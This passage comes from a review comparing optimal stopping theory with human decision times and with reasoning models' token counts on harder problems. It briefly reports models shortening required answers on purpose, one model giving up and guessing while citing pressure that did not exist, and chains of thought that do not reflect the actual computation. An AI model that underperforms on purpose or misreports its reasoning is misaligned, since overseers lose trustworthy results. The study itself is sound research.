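In the next short interval, the solver can expect to gain $q_t r\,dt$ and will pay $c\,dt$. Since $q_t$ only falls, a search that has stopped paying will never pay again. The solver should therefore quit when $q_t r = c$. At that moment the odds of solvability are $c/(r-c)$, and setting these equal to $\frac{q}{1-q}e^{-rT}$ gives the quitting time:

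$$T = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{q\,(r-c)}{(1-q)\,c}$$

The solver should not start if $r \le c/q$. The results below use $q = 0.5$ and $c = 0.01$.

| Rate $r$ (low means hard) | Quitting time | Solvable problems solved | Mean time of successful attempts | Mean time of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 89% | 7.3 | 15.4 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 75% | 10.8 | 21.4 |
| 0.03 | 23 | 50% | 10.2 | 19.9 |
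| 0.02 | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

A low rate has two opposing effects on the quitting time. When solutions come slowly, the solver must search longer without success before it has strong evidence that none exists. But each unit of search is also less likely to succeed, which favors quitting sooner, and on very hard problems this second effect is larger. The quitting time is longest at $r \approx 4.6c$, where it is about $0.28/c$. As the rate falls further, it drops steeply, from 23 to 0 between the last two rows.

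Even within a single problem, every failed attempt lasts exactly until the quitting time, and every successful one ends sooner. Over many attempts at a solvable problem with $r = 0.05$, three quarters succeed, after 10.8 units on average, and the rest fail after 28. Long failures can therefore occur even when the solver stops at a sensible time. The symmetric two-answer model predicts equal times for right and wrong answers, so the search model is closer to what Hassid and colleagues found in repeated attempts by reasoning models.

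The inverse-U again depends on the solver knowing the difficulty. If it did not know $r$ and gave every problem up to 20 units of time, the mean times for the five rows would be 10.5, 14.3, 16.3, 17.5 and 18.2, rising all the way.

### Do people's thresholds fall?

Bhui tested the falling threshold on 23 students at the California Institute of Technology, who made 200 choices each. For each choice, they watched 100 dots on a screen, some moving left, some moving right and the rest moving at random. They then chose left or right and earned money in proportion to the number of dots moving in the chosen direction. When the numbers moving left and right were close, the choice was hard and made little difference to their earnings, as in the theory. Bhui also told the students how the numbers of dots varied from trial to trial. They took about four seconds per choice and picked the better direction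 about two thirds of the time.

A falling threshold fitted 21 of the 23 students better than a constant one. For 16 of those 21, the theory's formula fitted better than a more flexible falling curve. When the difference between left and right was held equal, accuracy was about one percentage point lower for each extra second a choice took. Some choices took more than ten seconds, so the drop across the full range of the data is sizable.

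All of the fitted models reproduced the average times and accuracies well. They could be distinguished only by the longest response times, because models with a constant threshold predicted more very long deliberations than the students showed. It would therefore have been hard to tell from average times alone whether the students' thresholds fell.

Bhui cites a 2015 comparison by Hawkins and colleagues of many earlier experiments, which mostly supported constant thresholds rather than falling ones. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that such experiments may disagree because they differ in how they mix difficulties and set rewards, which would change the best threshold. So neither constant nor falling thresholds describe in general how people decide when to stop.

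People may also think for slightly too long. In a study that Bhui describes, Oud and colleagues (2016) gave participants personal deadlines in a similar task. Earnings rose even though the deadlines supplied no new information, but only by an average of 15 cents, against a typical payment of $18.29. In experiments with strategic games, Gill and Prowse found that players won less often when they thought for longer than usual in the same situation. A falling threshold predicts an effect in this direction, although a player who is confused for some other reason might also be both slow and wrong.

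### Recognising a hard problem

For an inverse-U, people would have to recognise hard problems early and then spend less time on them. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, studied both steps by asking participants to watch a canoe move back and forth on a screen and judge which side it would eventually reach. The canoe's position was the running total of evidence, so the researchers could directly observe each threshold, the amount of evidence at which a participant decided.

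In the first experiment, the canoe moved towards the correct side with probability 0.65 at each half-second step in easy trials and 0.51 in hard ones. Under Wald's test, a viewer who wants to be 86% sure in an easy trial must wait until the canoe has taken 3 more steps to one side than to the other, which takes about 4 seconds on average. In a hard trial, the viewer must wait for a lead of 46 steps, which takes about 14 minutes on average. Because the experiment ran in one-minute blocks and participants wanted to collect as many coins as possible, the best strategy in hard trials was to decide on very little evidence.

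Knowing that a problem is hard is evidently not enough to make everyone hurry. A coloured face indicated the difficulty of every trial, but several of the 26 participants included in the analysis did not learn to use a low threshold for the hard ones. The rewards also made this easier to learn than it would usually be, since an easy trial was worth 20 coins and a hard one only 1.

The second experiment, with 20 participants in the analysis, left out the announcement. The best strategy was now a single threshold that fell with time, but the data better fitted a model in which participants first tried to detect how hard the trial was and then set a threshold to match. In that model, participants conclude that a trial is hard if the canoe is still near the centre after a certain time. Their response to a hard trial therefore takes at least as long as recognising that it is hard.

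When a question depends on memory, people can recognize very quickly that they don't know the answer. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, describes a 1981 study by Glucksberg and McCloskey in which people quickly said "don't know" when they recalled nothing relevant, but took longer when they recalled relevant facts that didn't settle the question.

Some hard problems look easy, however. Ackerman describes an earlier experiment of hers in which participants could answer "I don't know". On word puzzles, they used this option about 25% of the time and got 55% of their submitted answers right. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions suggest a tempting wrong answer, they used it only 7% of the time, although their success rate was about 35%. If stopping depends on how hard a problem seems, solvers will spend as much time on these questions as on easy ones, but for a different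 reason than in the optimal-stopping model.

This matters for the studies that seem to support the inverse-U most directly. Gonçalves cites Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer (2013), who found that quick choices were better in simple situations and worse in complicated ones. He also cites Goldhammer and colleagues (2014), among others, for a similar reversal in the relationship between speed and ability. *Sometimes more is better, and sometimes less is better* (Becker, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) also reports that task complexity changes the correlation between response time and accuracy.

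The inverse-U would produce this reversal, since in a mix of problems errors are slower than right answers on the easy side of the peak and faster on the hard side. But tempting wrong answers would also make quick responses less accurate on complicated tasks, even if no solver had decided that further thought wasn't worthwhile. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, in *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off*, found inconsistent relationships between small changes in speed and accuracy in real-world settings, so the reversal may not be very regular.

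Confidence could help separate the explanations. Someone who stops because a problem is too hard should know that the answer is doubtful, while someone who falls for a tempting answer should feel fairly sure of it. Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026) sort people's decisions by both speed and confidence, and put quick decisions that the person is unsure about in a separate category. They use these categories to study how differently people perceive the same problem, not to measure the problem's complexity.

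### When people give up

Ackerman's own experiments, which had 596 participants in total, let people opt out of questions. In the first two experiments, participants solved verbal analogies such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?" by choosing among four answers. They rated their confidence in each answer, then submitted or withdrew it. In most groups, a correct submission earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2 and a withdrawn answer did not affect the score.

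People who took longer to answer were willing to submit answers with less confidence, which resembles a falling threshold. But their confidence when they gave up was unrelated to how long they had been thinking. It averaged between 30% and 47% across groups, compared with 73% to 82% for submitted answers. Ackerman concludes that people have a falling standard for answering, a separate and stable standard for giving up, and a limit on time.

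In all six groups that could opt out, withdrawn answers took longer on average than submitted ones. In one group recruited online, the averages were 17.3 seconds for withdrawn answers and 11.9 for submitted ones. Ackerman argues that opting out still saved time, because people mostly withdrew before they would otherwise have submitted a doubtful answer. The result fits the search model, in which failures take a long time, better than a model in which the solver recognises hard problems at once and drops them.

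However, these questions may not have been hard enough to show the falling side of the curve. Pilot participants had solved each of the English analogies between 35% and 85% of the time, apart from a few very easy items included to check attention. Guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Ackerman describes it as a robust finding across studies of learning and problem solving that people spend the most time on the most challenging items in a set. So people's times mostly rise with difficulty over the range that researchers usually give them.

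### Changing what time is worth

If people weigh the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes, they should change how long they think when the payoffs change. In *An economic approach to test-taking*, Borghans, Meijers and colleagues (2018) varied the incentives in a laboratory test and recorded what participants would have answered at other moments. More time raised the chance of a right answer in the same way under every incentive, but participants adjusted how much time they spent. In Ackerman's second experiment, a bonus for correct answers per minute cut the average time from 13.9 to 11.0 seconds without a significant loss of accuracy, and participants did not opt out more often.

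Larger rewards can make people think longer without improving their answers much. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered some of 1,236 college students in Nairobi very high stakes on tasks that commonly produce biased answers. Response times rose by 40%, while performance improved only slightly or not at all. Optimal stopping can partly account for this, because extra time raises accuracy only slightly on hard problems. For the hardest problem in the first table, a 40% longer mean time would raise accuracy only from 62% to about 64%. But when a task systematically misleads people, extra time may give them no useful evidence, and a solver who knew that would not think longer.

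People do not always find the best policy, even when it is simple. One of Ackerman's groups started with a bonus of 60 pence, lost 4 pence for each wrong submission and gained nothing for right ones. Participants could have kept the full bonus by immediately opting out of every question, but only one of the 63 opted out of them all. The others may have enjoyed the puzzles or felt obliged to try. Similarly, *Do humans produce the speed-accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?* tests four predictions about people who maximise their rewards per unit of time, and its two experiments support only some of them.

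Gonçalves's method for comparing difficulty without an answer key also relies on payoffs. Paying someone an extra cent for choosing one of the two options should shift choices more when the problem is harder, because the person is less sure which option is better. His 2024 draft mentions an experiment on this, then in progress with Nunnari and Zarate-Pina under the title *Revealing Complexity*. He says it confirms both the method and the theory's predictions about speed and accuracy, but he gives no design or numbers, so it adds little to the evidence. He leaves open whether the method would work on people who do not see at first how hard the problem is.

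## Do reasoning models' token counts rise and then fall as problems get harder?

Reasoning models usually write more on harder problems, but optimal stopping theory predicts that their token counts should fall again on problems they have little chance of solving. Several studies report this pattern, though token limits, excluded runs or a poor measure of difficulty can also cause such a fall.

### Longer chains for longer problems

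Yue and colleagues found that output length on HARP, their 2024 set of competition problems, still rose when they counted only the problems each model solved.

Yue and colleagues limited the two reasoning models in that study, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, to 8,192 tokens, after a trial on 100 random problems in which fewer than ten runs reached the limit. Fewer than 1% of runs failed to finish at the easiest level, but 40% of o1-mini's runs and 64% of o1-preview's failed to finish at the hardest, so length actually rose more steeply than measured. The limit also affected the success rates, because unfinished runs counted as wrong. On the hardest problems, o1-preview was right in 21.8% of all runs but in about 61% of the runs it finished, although those were probably on the easier problems in the group.

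Competition levels mix many sources of difficulty. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varied only the number of steps required. Its 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code each have 30 versions, which apply the same rule from 1 to 30 times. The rank correlation between the number of steps and the average number of tokens, which is 1 if the average always rises, was at least 0.967 for ten of the eleven models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The exception was a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, at 0.875 overall and −0.346 on the language questions. Accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, even though the models wrote more.

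*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar rise for a newer model, GPT-5.2, on three tasks that include deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. At low, medium and high effort settings, the model answers nearly every instance correctly, and its token count grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. With reasoning turned off, accuracy soon drops to chance as the problems grow. The tests included no problems large enough to make GPT-5.2 fail with reasoning turned on, so they cannot show whether its token count would eventually fall.

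Models do not always write a longer chain for a longer task, either. Zhang and colleagues also joined 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and compared the tokens used on each pair with the sum for its two problems solved separately. The two figures differed by 32% to 53% of the average sum, depending on the model. In their most striking example, DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens on a squaring problem but only 817 on a problem that required computing a sum and then squaring it.

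Length ranks those two problems in the wrong order if difficulty means the number of steps required, but in the right order if it means success rate, because the model solved the squaring problem 38% of the time and the combined one 50%. However, if Zhang and colleagues drew eight samples per problem, as in their main experiments, that difference is only one more correct answer.

Additional training can change how the length of a model's reasoning varies with difficulty. Zhang and colleagues retrained four models on about 3,900 examples, chosen so that the solution to each combined problem was about as long as the solutions to its parts together. In the smallest model, the rank correlation between steps and tokens rose from 0.875 to 0.977, and on the code questions it rose from 0.151 to 0.914. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 52.4%, compared with 49.3% after training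 on randomly chosen correct solutions. The relationship between length and difficulty may therefore change from one version of a model to the next.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The best-known report of a fall is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves needed |
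|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a line with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to $n$ |
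| Blocks World | Restack $n$ blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

They tested five reasoning models, counting OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort as two. The others were DeepSeek-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They drew 25 samples at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

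Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and eventually collapsed to almost zero. Token counts first rose roughly in proportion to puzzle size, then began to fall close to the size at which accuracy collapsed. The fall was sharpest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since most runs ended well below the token limit, Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models have a fundamental limit in how they increase their reasoning on harder problems.

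The curve resembles the inverted U that optimal stopping theory predicts, but the content of the chains fits the theory less well. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it usually reached the correct solution late, after several wrong attempts. Some of the tokens on easy puzzles therefore came after the model had written down the answer, when a solver trying to save time would have stopped.

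Size is also a usable measure of difficulty only when comparing versions of the same puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing may be rare in the training data.

### When the answer itself is long

Critics soon objected that these puzzles require very long answers. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write. At that rate, a full solution takes about 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, about 41,000 for 12 and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the token limit.

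Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, when they still had plenty of tokens left. He attributes this to the models shortening long answers on purpose. In one replication he cites, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

A model would reach the token limit on smaller puzzles if it rewrote the whole list of moves after each step. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) estimates that 64,000 tokens would then be enough for only seven or eight disks, and limits its own tests to eight. But Lawsen reports, after corrections from readers, that on large puzzles models usually write the final list directly.

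This objection applies to the fall in tokens as well as to accuracy. A model that stops because the answer is long and repetitive will produce a shorter chain, even if it can solve the puzzle. To test this, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. The number of tokens evidently depends on the form of answer requested as well as on the puzzle.

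In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied to the criticism. They point out that the first mistake usually comes at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. A limit on output length cannot explain such early mistakes. This defends the result on accuracy well, but it does not explain the fall in tokens. A model could make an early mistake and also cut its reasoning short because the full answer would be long.

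Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then started the next request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks. No answer was long, but success still declined as they added disks. Tokens per request rose with the number of disks while the model could solve the puzzle, then dropped at around eight disks.

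The long answer therefore cannot fully explain the fall. But tokens per request may also be biased. On a large puzzle the model tends to fail early, so the average covers mainly the opening moves. If those take less thought than later ones, the average would drop even if the model never reduced its effort on any move. The total for the whole puzzle is more biased, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note, because a run that fails on the first request uses few tokens however hard the puzzle is.

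When they had two copies of the model take turns proposing moves, success was lower, and the pair began to struggle at four disks. Token counts stayed high on the larger puzzles instead of falling, because the two copies often moved disks back and forth without making a mistake that would end the run. The length of a failed run therefore depends partly on what ends it.

Some criticism concerns accuracy alone. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) keeps the number of disks at ten and varies how many of the first moves the model has to write. Accuracy collapses as that number grows, in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating. Lawsen points out that if each token is right 99.99% of the time, the chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake is only about 37%. He considers this reasoning incomplete, because models can notice and correct mistakes. Accumulating errors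 would explain why long answers go wrong, but not why models write fewer tokens before giving those answers.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the collapse came from randomness in how the model chose each token. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, so that it always chose the most probable next token. Accuracy still collapsed, and on the Tower of Hanoi it did so at eight disks instead of nine. This experiment, too, concerns accuracy, not token counts.

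### Larger puzzles that are not harder

Lawsen's other main objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. They have since dropped the puzzles, but they stand by their finding that accuracy collapses, because the collapse usually began at three pairs, where a solution exists.

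The impossible puzzles could also have contributed to a fall in tokens, since a model might stop early if its reasoning shows that a puzzle has no solution. But only River Crossing had impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues report the rise and fall across most of their combinations of puzzle and model.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing experiment with only solvable puzzles and found that even these do not become steadily harder as they grow. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most tokens, and succeeded least often, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs using few tokens. These puzzles have a simple solution in which one pair stays in the boat and takes the other pairs across one at a time, which requires 197 crossings for 100 pairs.

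These results would show tokens rising and then falling if plotted against the number of pairs, but rising if plotted against failure rate, because the largest puzzles were among the easiest. A fall in tokens as puzzles grow is therefore evidence of early stopping only if success rates also keep falling.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The HorizonMath benchmark, from *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), includes problems hard enough to test whether token counts fall at high difficulty. Its 113 problems have answers a computer can check, such as an exact formula for a number or a construction that beats the best one known. Ten problems, at Level 0, already have solutions. The rest were unsolved when chosen by Wang and colleagues, who used their own judgement to sort them into three levels, from problems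 that known methods might solve to those that would need a major breakthrough.

These problems avoid one weakness of the puzzles, because the answer is often short even when it is very hard to find. They also resemble the search model from the previous section, in which the solver does not know whether it can find a solution. For some problems, such as finding three mutually orthogonal 10-by-10 Latin squares, no one knows whether a solution exists.

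The table shows average output tokens, in thousands. The first five rows include only failed runs. For GPT-5.4 Pro, Wang and colleagues give only the average over all runs.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
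| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (all runs) | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 |

Failed runs get shorter with each level for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 27% to 36% in total. GLM 5.1 shows a smaller decline after Level 1, and Kimi K2.6's failed runs are longest at Level 3. Only GPT-5.4 Pro shows a clear rise followed by a clear fall.

The total declines depend heavily on a few runs. Each of the first three models solved three of the ten Level 0 problems, and Wang and colleagues generally ran each problem once, so the Level 0 averages for failed runs come from only seven runs per model. More than half of each decline occurs between Level 0 and Level 1. From Level 1 to Level 3, the averages fall by 14% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 10% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

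Leaving out the successful runs also makes the decline larger, because they were short and, for these three models, all occurred at Level 0. With all runs included, token counts fall from Level 0 to Level 3 by 13% instead of 31% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and by 12% instead of 27% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Wang and colleagues take the shorter chains as a sign that models give up sooner on harder problems, and the text of some chains supports this. On a problem about the volume of a knot, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that it could not find the answer and was going to fail, then submitted a guess. It also mentioned time pressure, although there was no time limit in the prompt.

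They also counted words that mark a change of approach in the three models whose reasoning they could read. From Level 0 to Level 3, these words rose from 1.16 to 1.81 per thousand tokens in DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 1.45 to 3.41 in Kimi K2.6. But Kimi K2.6's chains did not get shorter, so abandoning each approach sooner does not necessarily mean that a model gives up on the problem earlier.

Wrong runs were longer than right ones in all seven models for which Wang and colleagues compare the two.

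| Model | Right runs (thousand tokens) | Wrong runs (thousand tokens) | Tokens per solved problem (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 18.4 | 39.9 | 0.322 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30.1 | 40.3 | 0.573 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3 | 23.1 | 0.836 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.7 | 63.0 | 2.328 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.8 | 82.4 | 3.025 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.2 | 62.1 | 3.463 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.5 | 59.2 | 6.656 |

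Harder problems do not explain this gap. Within Level 0, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 24.7 thousand tokens on the problems it solved and 79.1 thousand on those it failed, a larger gap than in its overall results. The Level 0 problems still differ from one another, but the result agrees with what Hassid and colleagues found in repeated attempts at the same question.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro use the fewest tokens on problems they solve, the most on problems they fail that have known solutions, and somewhat fewer on the hardest open problems. The search model predicts this order because failed attempts last longer than successful ones, but the solver quits sooner once success becomes very unlikely. Kimi K2.6 does not follow this order.

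The last column of the table divides all the tokens a model used on the benchmark by the number of problems it solved. It includes tokens from failed runs, so it doesn't show how many tokens a solution takes. GPT-5.6 Sol Max used 322,000 tokens per solved problem, but its successful runs averaged only 18,400. Kimi K2.6 has by far the highest figure, mainly because it solved one problem, while GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved 13.

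### What token limits and excluded runs do to the curve

If harder problems lead to longer runs, a token limit can flatten the rise in average length, as in HARP, but it cannot by itself make the average fall as long as researchers count each cut-off run at the limit. If they exclude those runs, the average can fall even though harder problems still lead to longer runs.

Suppose a fifth of runs end after 4,000 tokens with a wrong answer, whatever the size of the puzzle. The other runs need 20,000 tokens on a medium puzzle and 80,000 on a large one, but the limit is 64,000.

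| How the average treats unfinished runs | Medium puzzle | Large puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, so every run finishes | 16,800 | 64,800 |
| Counts them as 64,000 tokens | 16,800 | 52,000 |
| Leaves them out | 16,800 | 4,000 |

In the last row, tokens appear to fall by three quarters, although the model's full output would have been almost four times as long. This is because only the short runs are counted for the large puzzle.

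*The Illusion of Thinking* may have this problem to some extent. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only runs that followed the requested format, which includes a list of moves, so their filter might have removed runs that reached the limit before giving a final list. Their description of the filter does not give the number of runs it removed. The number of runs behind their results evidently varied, because they report 18.2% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on eight disks, which is possible with 4 correct runs out of 22 but not with 25 runs. They observe that most runs ended far below the limit, but this may describe only the runs that passed the filter. The number of runs excluded at each size would show whether this matters.

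Looking only at successful runs can hide a real fall in token counts. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025), published a few months before the Apple study, tested four reasoning models on Tents, a logic puzzle played on a grid. Among successful attempts, the token counts of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini rose roughly in proportion to the number of cells. None of the models solved a grid with more than 100 cells, so the successful attempts can't show whether token counts fell on larger grids.

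When Estermann and Wattenhofer also tested o3-mini on larger grids, its token count peaked at around 100 cells and then declined. They did not see this pattern in the other models. The Apple study also found its sharpest decline in o3-mini. Both studies therefore found that o3-mini wrote less on puzzles far beyond its ability, but they do not establish that reasoning models in general do so.

### Where the peak lies

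In the symmetric theory with two answers, the solver thinks longest about problems it gets right 86% of the time. In these studies, token counts peaked at much lower success rates. In the Apple study, token counts began to fall near the point where accuracy collapsed. In the Tents study, o3-mini used the most tokens at about the largest size that any model solved. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote the most at Level 1 of HorizonMath, where it solved only three problems, and less at Level 0, where it solved half.

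The search model is a fairer comparison, because a blind guess is worthless on most of these tasks. If a solution exists, the chance that the solver finds it before quitting is

$$s = 1 - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q\,(r-c)}$$

and the mean time spent is $s/r$. As before, $q$ is the solver's initial probability that it can find a solution, $r$ is the rate at which solutions arrive and $c$ is the cost of time. With $q = 0.5$, the mean time is longest at $r \approx 3.4c$, where the solver succeeds 59% of the time. A solver with higher initial confidence has its peak at a higher success rate, and one with lower confidence at a lower rate, but never below 50%.

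If the solver can tell at the start how hard a problem is, token counts that peak near total failure are therefore peaking later than expected for either model. Such late peaks are less surprising if a model learns how hard a problem is only by working on it.

Success rates on the puzzles are also hard to compare with the theory, because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete all 255 moves for eight disks in about 8% of attempts. It could be quite sure of every move and still usually fail, whereas the theory's 86% refers to confidence in the final answer.

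If these peaks are typical, token counts fall only on problems that a model almost never solves. On a benchmark where a model's success rates range from 95% down to 30%, token counts would probably rise steadily with difficulty, even if they fall on much harder problems.

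## Does reasoning length follow the time people take?

Even if a model uses fewer tokens on problems it almost never solves, reasoning length could still track difficulty among the problems it usually solves. The time people take can help test this because it measures difficulty without using the model's results.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they did not time the models because processing time depends more on hardware than on the effort a model puts into a problem.

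The published study covers seven tasks. In one, ARC, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) later reran DeepSeek-R1 on the other six tasks and compared its accuracy with people's.

| Task | Problems | People's accuracy | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy |
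|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals | 84 | 96.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 83.9% | 100% |
| Relational reasoning (if A exceeds B and B exceeds C, then A exceeds C) | 84 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

Problems that took people longer also tended to have longer chains of thought. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report that the correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across the seven task averages.

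The within-task figure matters more for ranking the items of a test. If the data have the usual bell-shaped scatter, a correlation of 0.57 means that, of two random problems from the same task, the one with the longer chain takes people longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Length therefore carries information about human time, but ranking problems by it would put about 31% of pairs in the wrong order.

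### A correlation over seven points

The much higher correlation of 0.97 comes from only seven tasks. If these were a random sample of all reasoning tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to above 0.99, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But de Varda and colleagues chose the tasks, and two of the seven are arithmetic in different formats.

A more serious problem is that the tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty. Arithmetic had the shortest human times and the shortest chains of thought, and ARC had the longest of both. Any property that differs between a short sum and a set of coloured grids, such as the amount of material to take in or the length of the answer, will correlate strongly with both measures. Seven task averages are too few to separate the effects of these properties from that of difficulty.

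Averaging also hides mismatches between chain length and human time on individual problems. Even if the two were unrelated within each of the seven tasks, the task averages could still line up almost perfectly, as long as the model wrote more on the tasks that take people longer.

The ranking of tasks also depends on the measure of difficulty. In the test by Hu, Peng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved every syllogism but missed about 6% of the sums written in words. By DeepSeek-R1's success rate, those sums were harder than the syllogisms, although the models spent fewer tokens on arithmetic than on any other type of problem.

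### Three objections and the replies

The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published three critical letters in 2026 and a reply to each from de Varda and colleagues.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that nobody had tested whether the reasoning tokens helped the model solve the tasks. They ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks under five conditions, one of which removed the reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. On 12 sums, the model also wrote about as much for single-digit numbers as for double-digit ones, whereas people took longer over the double-digit ones. They suggest that models write more on harder problems because they imitate training data in which such problems have longer worked solutions, without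 allocating extra computation to them.

Critics pointed out that models write long chains of thought even for 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that chains of thought are linked to accuracy and reflect established dimensions of problem complexity. Hu and Wang, citing this reply, attribute the long chains to a floor effect, in which the usual relationship does not hold among trivial problems.

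The objection counts strongly against the claim that models write more because they need to. In the test by Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training to reason at length, averages 95.9% accuracy on the six tasks in the table, against 97.2% for DeepSeek-R1. Long chains can hardly be necessary for most of these problems. But length could indicate difficulty even if the extra tokens didn't help the model reach the answer. If models have learned to write more on the kinds of problem that usually have long solutions, an evaluator could use length to rank familiar problems by difficulty, but would have less reason to trust it on unfamiliar ones.

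Yueqing Hu, who also led the follow-up studies by Hu and Wang and by Hu and colleagues, argued in the second letter that a chain of thought may help a model produce its next tokens without faithfully recording the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a chain need not be faithful for its length to match the effort of human thinking. People's spoken accounts of their own reasoning are not a transparent record either. De Varda had already told MIT News that chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably does not happen in words.

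Other research supports Hu's premise. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 paper in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' chains had minimal causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that models sometimes keep writing after their internal activations already reveal the final answer, and that stopping at that point saves up to 68% of tokens with little loss of accuracy. For an evaluator, this surplus text is a bigger problem than unfaithful wording because it adds length without helping to find the answer. How often models write past that point varies with task difficulty, so the surplus could change the relationship between length and difficulty as well as add noise.

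Dujmović's letter was about mechanism. It compared people and models to a bird and a car, whose behaviour could correlate closely even though they work in entirely different ways. De Varda and colleagues accepted that more evidence was needed, but called the agreement between reasoning length and people's times an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. They placed it at the "rational" level, which concerns how a solver should spend limited effort, and did not claim that people and models follow the same steps.

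An evaluator can rank problems by the length of a model's reasoning even if models and people don't solve them by the same mechanism. But a shared mechanism would be a reason to expect reasoning length to keep matching human times on new kinds of problems. Without one, the evaluator has to check each new kind against human times.

### Changing the effort setting

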